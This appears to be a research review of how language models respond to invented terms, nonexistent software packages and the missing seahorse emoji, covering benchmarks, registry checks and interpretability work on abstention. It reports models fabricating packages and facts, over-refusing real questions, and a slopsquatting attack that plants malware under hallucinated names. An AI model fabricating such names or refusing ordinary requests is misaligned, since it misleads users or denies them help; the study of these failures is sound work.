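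Models respond differently to impossible coding requests depending on the wording. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 such requests, many of them impossible because they named a software package or feature that does not exist. Models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs", but for only 43% of those that began "I'm learning". Each request appeared in only one wording, but the ranking of wordings by how often they led to baseless code stayed the same after the researchers controlled for request type.

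In 19% of the failures that Dasu and colleagues recorded, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The share was 29% for the three models that failed least and 4% for the two oldest. The system around the model could therefore treat doubt in an answer as a warning, even when the model does not decline. PhantomBench may count a sufficiently cautious answer as an abstention, so its failure rates are not comparable with those of Dasu and colleagues.

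### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models are not reliably better at declining. In the Qwen 3 family, the failure rate on questions about the meaning of invented terms fell from 22.8% with 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% with 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% with 32 billion. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters failed on 50.9%, almost twice the rate of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. These two models differ in version as well as size, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

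Dasu and colleagues found that model size helped much more with impossible tasks than with nonexistent names. The failure rate on tasks that break a known theorem or contradict themselves fell from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those of at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and other software features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This is likely because a model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but those principles can't show that a well-formed name is unused.

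Results vary widely among large models. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest in the study at 671 billion parameters, wrote code for every nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package it was asked about. It supplied installation instructions, options and a security tip for one of these, *dotenv-vault-lite*. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model with 428 billion parameters, failed on 31% of the requests involving nonexistent software. But on 28 of the study's 361 requests, some of them quite ordinary, it used its whole output limit on reasoning and gave no answer.

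Reasoning models did well on existence questions in PhantomBench but badly on the others. DeepSeek-R1 32B failed on 9% of existence questions about terms and 67% of meaning questions. GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate on meaning questions fell from 54.8% at the low reasoning setting to 41.0% at the medium one, but this may be mostly because the rates cover only finished answers. At the medium setting, the model ran out of space before finishing its answer on almost 20% of the questions, and counting all of those as failures would raise the rate to about 53%.

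Training on medical or legal text did not consistently help models spot invented terms in their own field. MedGemma 4B failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it was built from. But BioMistral failed on 76%, up from 67% for its base model, and the legal model SaulLM failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for general-purpose Mistral. Jung and Gonen do not test why. Specialist training can teach a model more real terms, but it can also teach it to write fluently about invented terms that sound real.

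### Do models also decline on common terms?

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench, so declining questions about invented terms is informative only if the same model answers questions about real ones. Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same types of question about common terms and entities that each appear at least 500 times in the corpus. Many models declined far more often when the terms were invented. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which had the lowest failure rates on the full benchmark, also tended to decline more questions about common terms. Part of their success therefore comes from declining more in general.

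Not every refusal on a common term is over-abstention. Jung and Gonen found that models often declined questions about common terms because the question did not apply. The question of where a chemical concept is located, for example, may have no sensible answer. A fairer estimate of over-abstention would use only questions that have answers.

For a stricter comparison in the software study, Dasu and colleagues changed some of their impossible requests just enough to make them possible, for instance by replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. Only 1 of 1,547 answers to these requests was a wrongful refusal. So when these models refused, they almost always had good reason to. But the result does not show how they would treat real but obscure packages.

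### Rarity or nonexistence?

If a model declines to answer because a term is unfamiliar, it should also decline when asked about real terms it has rarely seen. To test this, Jung and Gonen collected terms and entities that appear no more than 15 times in the corpus. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two kinds of item (terms and entities). Abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare items and 0.31 with those for common items.

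Models also declined invented and rare items in similar ways. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance or suggesting another term, and measured how far the mix differed between groups of items, from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare items and 0.43 between invented and common ones. OLMo-7B is especially informative because its developers trained it on the same corpus that Jung and Gonen searched, so the invented phrases were absent from its pretraining text. Its differences were 0.05 and 0.30, respectively.

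These results suggest that models may be detecting rarity instead of nonexistence, but the correlation alone does not prove it. Suppose one model declines on 90% of invented terms and 60% of rare ones, while another declines on 50% and 20%. The two rates are perfectly correlated across the models, yet each model declines 30 percentage points more often on invented terms. The correlation does not measure how well a model separates individual invented terms from rare ones. An AUC for the two groups would, but Jung and Gonen do not report one.

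A smaller experiment did find a difference. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked recent models, including GPT-5.2, about both invented and obscure real artworks and papers. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Questions about real and invented items used the same templates, such as asking who wrote a given paper. Models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text, which lead the model to guess, while an invented one leaves none.

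Both findings fit a familiarity signal that varies by degree. The fewer traces a model has of a term, the more likely it would be to decline. But a real term can also leave no trace, such as a Korean word coined after the model's training ended. A model that relies on familiarity could not tell that word from an invented one. A lack of familiarity can therefore justify saying "I don't know this term", but saying "there is no such term" requires further evidence.

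Familiarity can also mislead models in the other direction, when an invented term resembles real ones. In PhantomBench, models were somewhat more likely to fabricate answers about invented items that closely resembled the real names they came from, or to whose wording a language model assigned a higher probability. The correlations were weak, about 0.2, but they had the same direction in all seven models. Dasu and colleagues found that models fell for misspelled names of real packages 14% of the time, but wrote code for correctly spelled, nonexistent JavaScript packages 94% of the time.

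### Asking the model about its own word

Models did much better when asked directly whether a term existed, which suggests that a reverse-lookup system could let the model propose a word, then ask in a separate question whether that word exists. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) describes this method for references that a model has generated. It asks the model several times whether a title exists and scores the title by the share of "yes" answers. One version of the question mentions that a language model produced the reference, and another also includes other references for comparison.

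Asking a model whether a term exists may work less well for words the model generated itself than for PhantomBench's terms. A program assembled those terms without regard to what any model would write, whereas a model generates words to which it assigns high probability. Since models more readily accept invented terms as real when they sound probable, their own inventions should be harder for them to reject.

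An existence question that detects most invented words can still reject too many real ones. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 words, 50 of them invented, and the question detects invented words at the rate Gemini 3.6 Flash achieved on PhantomBench terms. It would reject about 47 of the 50. If it also rejected 5% of the 950 real words, or about 48, a rejected word would be about as likely to be real as invented. Most of the wrongly rejected words would probably be rare, and people often use reverse dictionaries to find rare words.

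A second model is not an independent check if it makes the same mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran a small test in which a larger Llama model took over when a smaller one kept suggesting suspicious Python packages. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 requests, often with the same names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found 104 package names that five models from four companies all invented. Neither study had one model judge another's answer, but both suggest that agreement between models is weak evidence that a name is real.

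### Looking the word up

Searching an outside source avoids this problem, and Churilov's study tests this approach directly on names taken from models' own answers. He gave each of the five models about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model. He then extracted the package names from their answers and checked them against PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model named them. Some questions may have included a package name, but the study is still closer to reverse lookup than PhantomBench, which always supplies the invented term.

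A lookup can mistake real terms for invented ones, as happened in Churilov's first attempt, which used fixed lists of packages from 2025. Of the 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 that this check marked as invented, at least 241 (17%) referred to real packages. In 51 cases, the package was missing from the list. In 189, the model had correctly written the name that Python code uses to load the package, which can differ from the name in the registry. For example, programmers install *opencv-python* but write *cv2* in their code. Similarly, a dictionary that lists only base forms could reject an inflected word.

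In his revised method, Churilov queried each live registry in two ways, repeated the queries at least 12 hours later, and called a name absent only if every result agreed. This works because each registry is the authority on which packages it holds. Checking dictionaries the same way would show only that those dictionaries lack the word.

A system can also apply the list while the model generates its answer. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks any token that could not continue a package name on an approved list, so the model cannot output an unlisted name. The model can still choose the wrong listed name, as can a reverse dictionary whose last step searches a dictionary, so the system needs a way to decline when no listed name fits.

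Checking whether a term exists is a weak test, because a real term can still be the wrong answer. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called *pywfm* for reading waveform files from an oscilloscope. Dasu and colleagues found that a package of that name exists but does something unrelated. It would pass an existence check, as would *isolationism* given as the answer to a description of *unilateralism*.

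Web search covers more words than any dictionary, and Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helps commercial chatbots decline to answer questions about invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing. They give three reasons it does not solve the problem. A search for a rare term may return a few results, but the model may still describe the term wrongly. Searches in languages other than English may find too little even for real terms. Some users, such as those in health care or national security, cannot send their queries to an outside service.

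Fan and colleagues measured the first of these problems in answers to research questions. Web search cut the share of claims with a wrong or nonexistent reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One reason is that the models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Models could make the same error with a technical term defined only in a paper.

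Search results can also mislead when a term is not in real use. A search for *entermolecule chemistry* may now return Jung and Gonen's paper, which mentions the phrase only as an example of something that does not exist. Counting results would make the phrase look like a rare term, so the system has to read the pages to see whether anyone uses it with an established meaning.

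## How models respond to descriptions that no term fits

A direct test of abstention in reverse lookup would give models a mix of descriptions, some of real words and others of lexical gaps or invented concepts, and ask for the word each time. We found no published test of this kind, though one may exist, so we don't know how often models respond to descriptions that no word fits by giving a wrong real word, inventing a word or abstaining.

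Researchers could build such a test from existing work. Jung and colleagues' methods for finding lexical gaps could supply concepts that have a word in one language but not in another. Hill and colleagues checked their descriptions by asking two people to list up to three words that fitted each one. Researchers could reverse this check and keep only descriptions for which a large group, including specialists, finds no word.

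The closest evidence comes from tasks with a closed list of names, such as a scientific vocabulary, the set of emoji or a registry of software packages. Researchers can establish that an item is missing from such a list by checking every entry.

### Three different errors

When no term fits a description, a model that should decline can instead give a related word, such as *bossiness* for a habit that might annoy your spouse. It can coin a word, such as *irkstom*, from *irksome* and *custom*. It can also falsely claim that a word exists, for example by replying that English has a word for this habit. A model that presents *irkstom* as an established word is both coining a word and falsely claiming that it exists. Openly offering *irkstom* as a suggestion is not an error, and the user may find the word useful.

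A dictionary search would catch *irkstom* but not *bossiness*, which is a real word. If the model's output states only that a word exists, there is nothing to look up until someone prompts the model for the word.

Models sometimes coin words when no standard word meets a requirement. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), models wrote rhyming Greek verse while a program checked the rhymes. Some of the verse contained invented words, which the researchers think appeared because no standard word fit the rhyme. Claude 4.5 produced *tharrama*, which they read as a blend of the Greek words for courage and dawn. Other inventions had no clear meaning, but all except some English nonsense from Llama models followed the sound patterns of Greek. A word that looks right for its language may therefore still be invented. The experiment doesn't show how often models coin words in ordinary lookups, because the missing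 words had to fit a sound as well as a meaning.

### Biological findings with no available term

*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that use tools over many steps, on a task similar to reverse lookup. The agents received the name and a short description of a fruit-fly gene, searched 16,898 papers for what the gene does, and labelled their findings with terms from the Gene Ontology, a fixed vocabulary of about 48,000 terms. The researchers compared these labels with those that expert curators had assigned.

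In one experiment, the researchers took 124 of the 770 correct pairs of a gene and a term and blocked the terms, so the agents could not find them with the search tool or give them as answers. These terms were rare and highly specific, and each appeared in only one of the papers. The agents could still choose another term or describe the finding in their own words. Using their own words is close to saying that the vocabulary has no term for the finding.

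A team of agents running GPT-5-mini scored 48.4% on the hidden terms and 55.4% on the available ones. These scores give partial credit for related terms. For N correct terms,

score = (1/N) Σ max sim(g, p),

where g is a correct term, p ranges over the agents' top 20 answers for that gene, and sim is a similarity from 0 to 1 based on the structure of the vocabulary. A score of 48.4% therefore doesn't mean that the agents found nearly half of the hidden terms. Much of it came from near neighbours, such as *heart development* for the hidden term *adult heart development*. Having to substitute seems to have cost the agents only 7 points, and some of that gap may be due to the hidden terms being rarer.

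The agents wrote only 49 descriptions of their own. Another language model matched 44 of these to a term in the full vocabulary, but only 6 matched a hidden term exactly. The average similarity to the hidden terms was 0.19. At best, the agents recovered about 5% of the 124 hidden items by describing them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents often find the right area of biology but rarely propose useful new terms.

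Scoring may have contributed to this, because an agent lost nothing by adding a wrong term to its list. The substitutions were also fairly mild. A gene involved in adult heart development is involved in heart development, so the broader label is true but loses detail, whereas *isolationism* is the wrong answer to a description of *unilateralism*.

The hidden terms exist outside the restricted vocabulary, and GPT-5-mini may have learned many of them in training. On the full set of gene functions, agents that read no papers scored 50%, compared with 54% for agents that read 16 papers per gene. The experiment shows how agents behave when the right term is unavailable, but with a real lexical gap, there would be no such term to remember.

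### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, people noticed that some chatbots could not handle a request for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist in Unicode, the standard that gives each character a code. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-5, repeatedly contradicted itself and produced a string of horses, unicorns and sea animals. Claude did little better, while Gemini and Meta AI correctly said that the emoji did not exist.

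Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, analysed the failure in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* According to her site, vgel.me, the post uses the logit lens technique to show why models get stuck in loops.

Many people falsely believe that a seahorse emoji exists. Heise describes Reddit and TikTok users who are sure they remember it. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel for why models make the same mistake. Models may have learned it from what people wrote, or both people and models may infer that the emoji exists because Unicode has so many other sea animals. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but Unicode rejected it in 2018.

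Next, the model forms a representation of what the user requested. The output step normally turns only the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers too, to show which tokens each would favour. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel used this method and found something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji" in late layers.

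The output step then has to turn this state into tokens. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation by Brian Huang. The model has a stored vector wᵢ for each token i. It scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state h, which is larger when the two align more closely. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h).

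If an emoji exists, training can bring h close to the vector of its token, or of its first token if it has several. There is no seahorse emoji and so no such vector, and the highest score goes to a nearby emoji, such as a fish.

The probabilities always add up to 1, however poor the best match is. Suppose only three tokens are available, for a fish, a horse and a shell, and they score 10, 9 and 8. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. A high probability therefore means that a token fits better than the other tokens, but it may still fit poorly.

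Once the fish is in the text, the model processes it as input and may recognise the mistake. If it does, it writes something like "wait" and tries again, but there is still no right token. seahorse-bench, a collection of model answers, includes one from Kimi K2 that offers a unicorn, a horse and an octopus, rejecting each in turn. The answer then correctly says that there is no standalone seahorse emoji, but goes on to claim that a 2023 update added a seahorse. The model could reject a wrong neighbour after producing it, but it still made another error.

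The layer readings are useful evidence about the middle of this process, but they don't show that the model had a signal that the emoji was missing. "Seahorse" and "emoji" were both in the user's request, so they would likely appear in the readings whether or not the emoji existed. A test for such a signal would have to compare these readings with those for real emoji, including rare ones. The method also requires access to hidden states, and of the models Spicker lists, only Llama 3's are available. The explanation for ChatGPT and Claude is therefore inferred from their similar behaviour.

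Spicker goes further, arguing that the models' knowledge of the world is correct and only their output vocabulary is at fault, so training them on more facts would not help. But a model that says the emoji exists has a fact wrong. Every model can also write "there is no seahorse emoji" in ordinary tokens, as Gemini and Meta AI did. The output step explains why a model that starts to display the emoji produces a fish, but not why it starts to display one.

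A model can join word fragments into a new word that readers will see, but no combination of tokens will display a standard seahorse emoji. When no word matches a description, a model may therefore either invent one or give an existing word with a similar meaning.

### How later models handle the seahorse

Results were still mixed in late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* shows eight answers to "Show me a seahorse emoji" without naming the models. Three correctly say there is no such emoji. Two offer to insert it, one of them giving a code that belongs to the dodo. Two present another animal as the seahorse. The last makes a very long series of failed attempts, states partway through that the emoji doesn't exist, and ends with a seahorse drawn in text characters.

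Most models available in early 2026 correctly said no when asked directly whether a seahorse emoji exists. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* puts questions to several models, which can read each other's answers before a final vote. In one debate on the seahorse question, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all said no, while Kimi K2.5 said yes and dated the emoji to a 2018 version of Unicode. In another Opper debate, Kimi K2.5 gave a 2022 version instead, and the older GPT-5 also said the emoji existed.

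In a further Opper debate, Kimi cited the code U+1F9AD to support its claim. Another model objected that this was the flamingo emoji, but it is the seal. Models can correctly deny that an item exists and still give false details. Jung and Gonen found something similar when they checked abstentions on invented terms.

The result was different when a request presupposed that the emoji existed. Asked about a message containing a seahorse emoji, all six models voted to "present" one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro voted for it even though they noted that no such emoji exists, and Kimi K2.5 used a squid. The only other option contradicted itself, so the models had no good way to decline. Even so, the result resembles PhantomBench's finding that models respond differently when asked whether a term exists than when asked what it means.

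These trials were few and informal, the models could influence one another, and some models cited web searches. The missing seahorse emoji also became famous, so newer models may have learned the answer from articles about the failure. Missing emoji that few people have discussed would better test whether models have improved at recognising gaps.

### Invented package names

Studies of programming have much larger samples. A user describes a task, and the model writes code that names the packages it needs. In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Churilov reports that invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open ones. Spracklen's study found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were never produced by more than one model.

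Churilov's follow-up, which he revised in November 2026, gave the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
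| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the follow-up, did about as well as the commercial ones. The best rate in the follow-up, 3.6%, was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's, the best in the earlier study. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the earlier study used fixed lists of packages. With Churilov's original list-based method, the five models had rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which suggest even less progress.

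GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers with an invented name but the highest share of invented names among its package mentions. The first share was low partly because the model gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. If it had mainly refused the questions most likely to lead to invented names, its remaining package mentions might have been unusually reliable. They were not, although the questions it answered may have differed from the rest in other ways. Churilov ran the model with minimal reasoning and counted empty replies as refusals, so a refusal doesn't mean that the model recognised that a package was missing.

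The type of question also affects how often models invent package names. Across the five models, invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions for the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% for the two sets written by a language model. Raj and Sahu gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer. Invented names appeared at rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit them.

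A low average rate of invented names can hide frequent failures on requests that have no good answer. Suppose no suitable package exists for 5% of questions, and a model invents one for 60% of these and never otherwise. Only 3% of all its answers would contain an invented name, but it would fail on most of the questions where it should say that no package exists. We can't tell from Churilov's rates whether this happens, because they don't separate questions that have a suitable package from those that don't.

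Some invented names are probably failed attempts at real ones. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one character edit away from a registered package, and those 54 accounted for 58% of all mentions of the 104. A few may be that close by chance, since the registries hold about 5 million names, but many look like misspellings. These would be naming failures, and the right response would be to find the correct spelling.

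Models also tell users to install *@ember/service* separately, but this module of the JavaScript framework Ember is available only as part of the main Ember package. Churilov suggests that models have extended the usual naming pattern to things that cannot be installed on their own. He also thinks that the companies' shared training data may contain informal package names, which would help explain why different models invent the same ones. Whatever the cause, a model that gives an install command implies that the package exists.

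An invented package name can also become real. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and publishes malicious code under it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Some registrations may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. But a system that checked only whether a package existed would now accept all 25, although none existed when the models produced them.

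## Signals inside the model

A dictionary or registry can check a name only after the model has produced it. A signal inside the model might give a warning while the model is still processing the request. The best-studied signals of this kind respond to whether a name in the question is familiar, but the question in a reverse lookup doesn't contain one.

### Recognising a name in the question

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for parts of the model that responded to only one of the two groups.

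The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large set. Each component is a fixed direction, a list of numbers that can be scaled up or down in the sum, and many components correspond to a recognisable property of the text. For each of four kinds of name, the researchers scored every component by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. They then picked the component whose lowest score across the four kinds was highest, so that it would work for all of them. It was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The reverse search found a component that was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

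These responses alone don't show that the model uses the components, so Ferrando and colleagues tested how changing them affected its answers to 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name component to the hidden states made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question. Altering the weights so that no layer could write this component made refusals much rarer. The additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they show only what the component can do at an unnatural strength. Altering the weights gives better evidence that the model normally relies on the component. A larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

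The unknown-name component also interferes with recall. Attention heads are the parts of a model that copy information between tokens, and some retrieve facts about a name. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the component lowered the weight even for known names.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a related mechanism in 2025. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) explain in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* that, under this proposal, the model declines by default, but components that recognise a known name suppress this default so that the model can answer. If they suppress it by mistake, the model makes something up. The Anthropic team supported this account with interventions that produced both refusals and false answers.

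The two accounts are consistent if Ferrando's unknown-name component is part of the default that a familiar name switches off. In that case, adding the known-name component should have cut refusals sharply, but in Gemma it reduced them only slightly. The two teams studied different models and may have found different parts of the mechanism.

Neither account applies directly to reverse lookup. If models declined whenever a familiar name was missing, they would decline most requests for a word, but they correctly answer most requests for common words. Perhaps familiar words in the description also suppress the default of declining, or the default does not apply to such requests. The components could still help once the model has proposed a word. The unknown-name component might respond to a coinage such as *irkstom*, although Ferrando and colleagues tested only names of people, places and works.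 It should not respond to *isolationism*, because the model knows that word.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a component that may suit descriptions better, because they read it at the end of the whole question. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 on questions that a small chat model tried to answer. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. But every question in this test named a film, a city or a song, so the component may partly reflect how familiar that name was.

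### Directions that make a model decline

Itai and colleagues looked for a direction that controls whether a model declines. They built pairs of questions that differ only in a name. One question asks who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*, and its partner asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist. For 64 pairs, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, averaged the states for each kind of name, and subtracted one average from the other:

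r = mean(x for invented names) − mean(x for real names).

Dividing r by its length gives a direction r̂ of length 1. They then added a multiple m of this direction to the hidden state at one layer while the model answered new questions:

x′ = x + m r̂.

They tested this on 128 other pairs, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model. With m = 16 in some of the middle layers, the model declined more questions about invented names, but also more about real names. With m = −16, it declined fewer questions about invented names. For example, when asked when a fictional baseball team called the Eco Tough-Guys last had a no-hitter, the unmodified model replied that this was not a recognised team. After the subtraction, it answered "June 15th, 2023". Random directions of the same length had no clear effect.

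Because the addition increased both kinds of abstention, it seems to lower the model's threshold for declining without giving it better information about which names exist. Itai and colleagues cite supporting work by Joad and colleagues (2026), who found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but a similar trade-off between refusing and over-refusing whichever direction they added.

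The invented-name direction also overlaps slightly with the directions Itai and colleagues computed for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. They measured the overlap by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layers where each direction worked best, the invented-name direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the ambiguity direction and 0.19 with the harm direction. Two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, because hidden states in this model have 2,560 numbers. The overlap is therefore real but small, since directions with a cosine of 0.19 share only about 4% of their squared length.

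Even this small overlap may matter in practice. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, the model invented an actress for a nonexistent film character. Weakening refusals to make a model less cautious could therefore also make it fabricate more.

The invented-name direction may represent unfamiliarity rather than nonexistence, because its pairs contrast invented names with real ones that people have asked about and include no separate group of rare real names. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, raises a similar concern that directions for unanswerable questions may track how plausible a question sounds. Using matched pairs did solve a different problem. When Itai and colleagues took the two kinds of question from separate datasets, the directions had weaker effects, probably because the averages also differed in topic and wording.

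Predicting whether a model will decline is also different from predicting whether its answer would be right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why refusal should be easier to predict from hidden states. The model's computation determines whether it declines or makes something up, so its hidden states must contain that information. Correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In that study, hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best features of the prompt, but 2.5 points less accurately among obscure items. Both differences were within the variation between test runs.

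### Traces of a name in the description

Interventions can also test whether a description leads the model to the right name before it produces any word. Cárdenas Piepereit used 200 concrete nouns and three models with between 0.5 and about 4 billion parameters. He compared hidden states by similarity and also used activation patching, which copies some of a model's hidden states from a run on one prompt into a run on a second prompt and measures how the output changes. The first prompt described an object, the second referred only to "this object", and both ended with "This object is called". If copying a state makes the correct name more probable, the state carried information that the model can use to produce that name.

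Some of this increase could come from copying the states of any description, so Cárdenas Piepereit compared it with the effect of copying states from descriptions of unrelated objects and of one similar object. The table gives the gain in the natural logarithm of the name's probability. A gain of 1 makes the name 2.7 times as probable.

| Hidden states copied | Gain over unrelated objects | Gain over a similar object |
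|---|---|---|
| Whole description, halfway through the layers | 6.8 to 16.6 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Whole description, three-quarters through | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Last word of the prompt only, halfway through | 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| Last word of the prompt only, three-quarters through | 4.6 to 13.1 | 0.7 to 4.3 |

Copying the states for a whole description produced the largest gains, but these are the least informative. Copying them is close to giving the second run the description itself, from which the model can work out the name, so it should beat a description of something unrelated. Copying only the state at "called" is a stricter test, and it made almost no difference halfway through the layers. The information needed to produce the name seems to reach that position in later layers.

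The similarity measure gave much stronger results in the middle layers. It compared the state at "called" with the states that follow the correct name and ten control names matched for token count and familiarity to the model. The score was 1 if the correct name ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third and so on, so guessing would average 0.27. In their best layers, the three models averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91. The logit lens, which shows which tokens a state makes likely, stayed near chance through most of the middle layers.

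One explanation is that the middle layers represent the object more clearly than they represent its name. Removing the parts of the state most directly tied to the name's tokens hardly changed the similarity scores, with the highest falling from 0.91 to 0.89. If that explanation is right, a strong result on this measure is poor evidence that a name exists, because a model could also form a clear representation of an object that nobody has named.

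When a model failed to name an object but could match the name to its description, patching the whole description still raised the name's probability, but the increase was about 5 to 12 times smaller than for similar objects the model could name. The similarity scores did not differ reliably between the two groups.

None of these measures could serve directly as a warning in a reverse lookup, because computing them requires the correct name. Cárdenas Piepereit also tested a measure that does not require the name, the consistency between a model's states for a description and for its paraphrase. In Phi-3-mini, the largest model, consistency was about the same for failures (0.87) as for matched successes (0.83). In SmolLM2-1.7B it was lower for failures, at 0.78 against 0.93, but this difference did not hold up under further checks. The smallest model had too few matched objects to draw a conclusion.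 All 200 objects have names, so the experiment does not show whether descriptions of nameless things produce less consistent states.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest word

A system without a known target word could instead check whether any word comes close to the intended meaning. Jung and colleagues used this idea to find lexical gaps between Korean and English. They took emotion adjectives from a hand-checked list that marks which ones have no single-word equivalent in the other language. They compared 19 Korean and 27 English adjectives that had no equivalent with 209 Korean and 235 English adjectives that had one.

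Researchers put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean version, and extracted a vector for it from bilingual language models. They then found the nearest adjective in the other language. This neighbour should be farther away for a gap word, which has no equivalent, than for a word that has one.

Some words have vectors that lie close to almost everything, which would hide a gap. The researchers therefore used a similarity score that corrects for crowded neighbourhoods:

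score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y).

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. A word scores high only if it is closer to x than its closeness to words in general would predict.

Across thousands of combinations of models, layers and ways of processing the vectors, gap words had lower scores than other words in 94% of cases for Korean and 97% for English. Jung and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on scores from several models and layers, testing each word with a classifier trained on the others. It separated gap words from other words with an AUC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. At their chosen cutoff, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed *lovesick* and a Korean adjective with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English word.

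The classifier must also have flagged many words that do have equivalents. Given these hit rates and AUCs, it must have flagged at least about 30 of the 209 Korean words and 50 of the 235 English ones, so no more than about four in ten flagged words could be real gaps. That is useful for someone compiling a dictionary, because an expert can check a short list. Telling users "there is no such term" at the same cutoff would usually be wrong. The researchers also chose some of the classifier's settings after seeing results for the same words, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

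A reverse lookup would start from a description and compare its vector with that of every word in the vocabulary. Hill and colleagues' reverse dictionary already does this and would need only a cutoff. But a vague or badly written description of a real word could also have a vector far from that of every word. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from words with known meanings within one area of vocabulary.

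### What else a probe can pick up

A trained probe could combine many such clues, but it may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Most obviously, if some questions are hard for every model, a probe can predict errors by recognising those questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested for this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On standard tests, a model's own states gave no advantage. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Xia and colleagues' word experiment has the same problem, since other models' failures predicted a model's failure better than its own probe did.

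Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. So hidden states can contain information beyond difficulty, but an ordinary test across different questions may not reveal how much.

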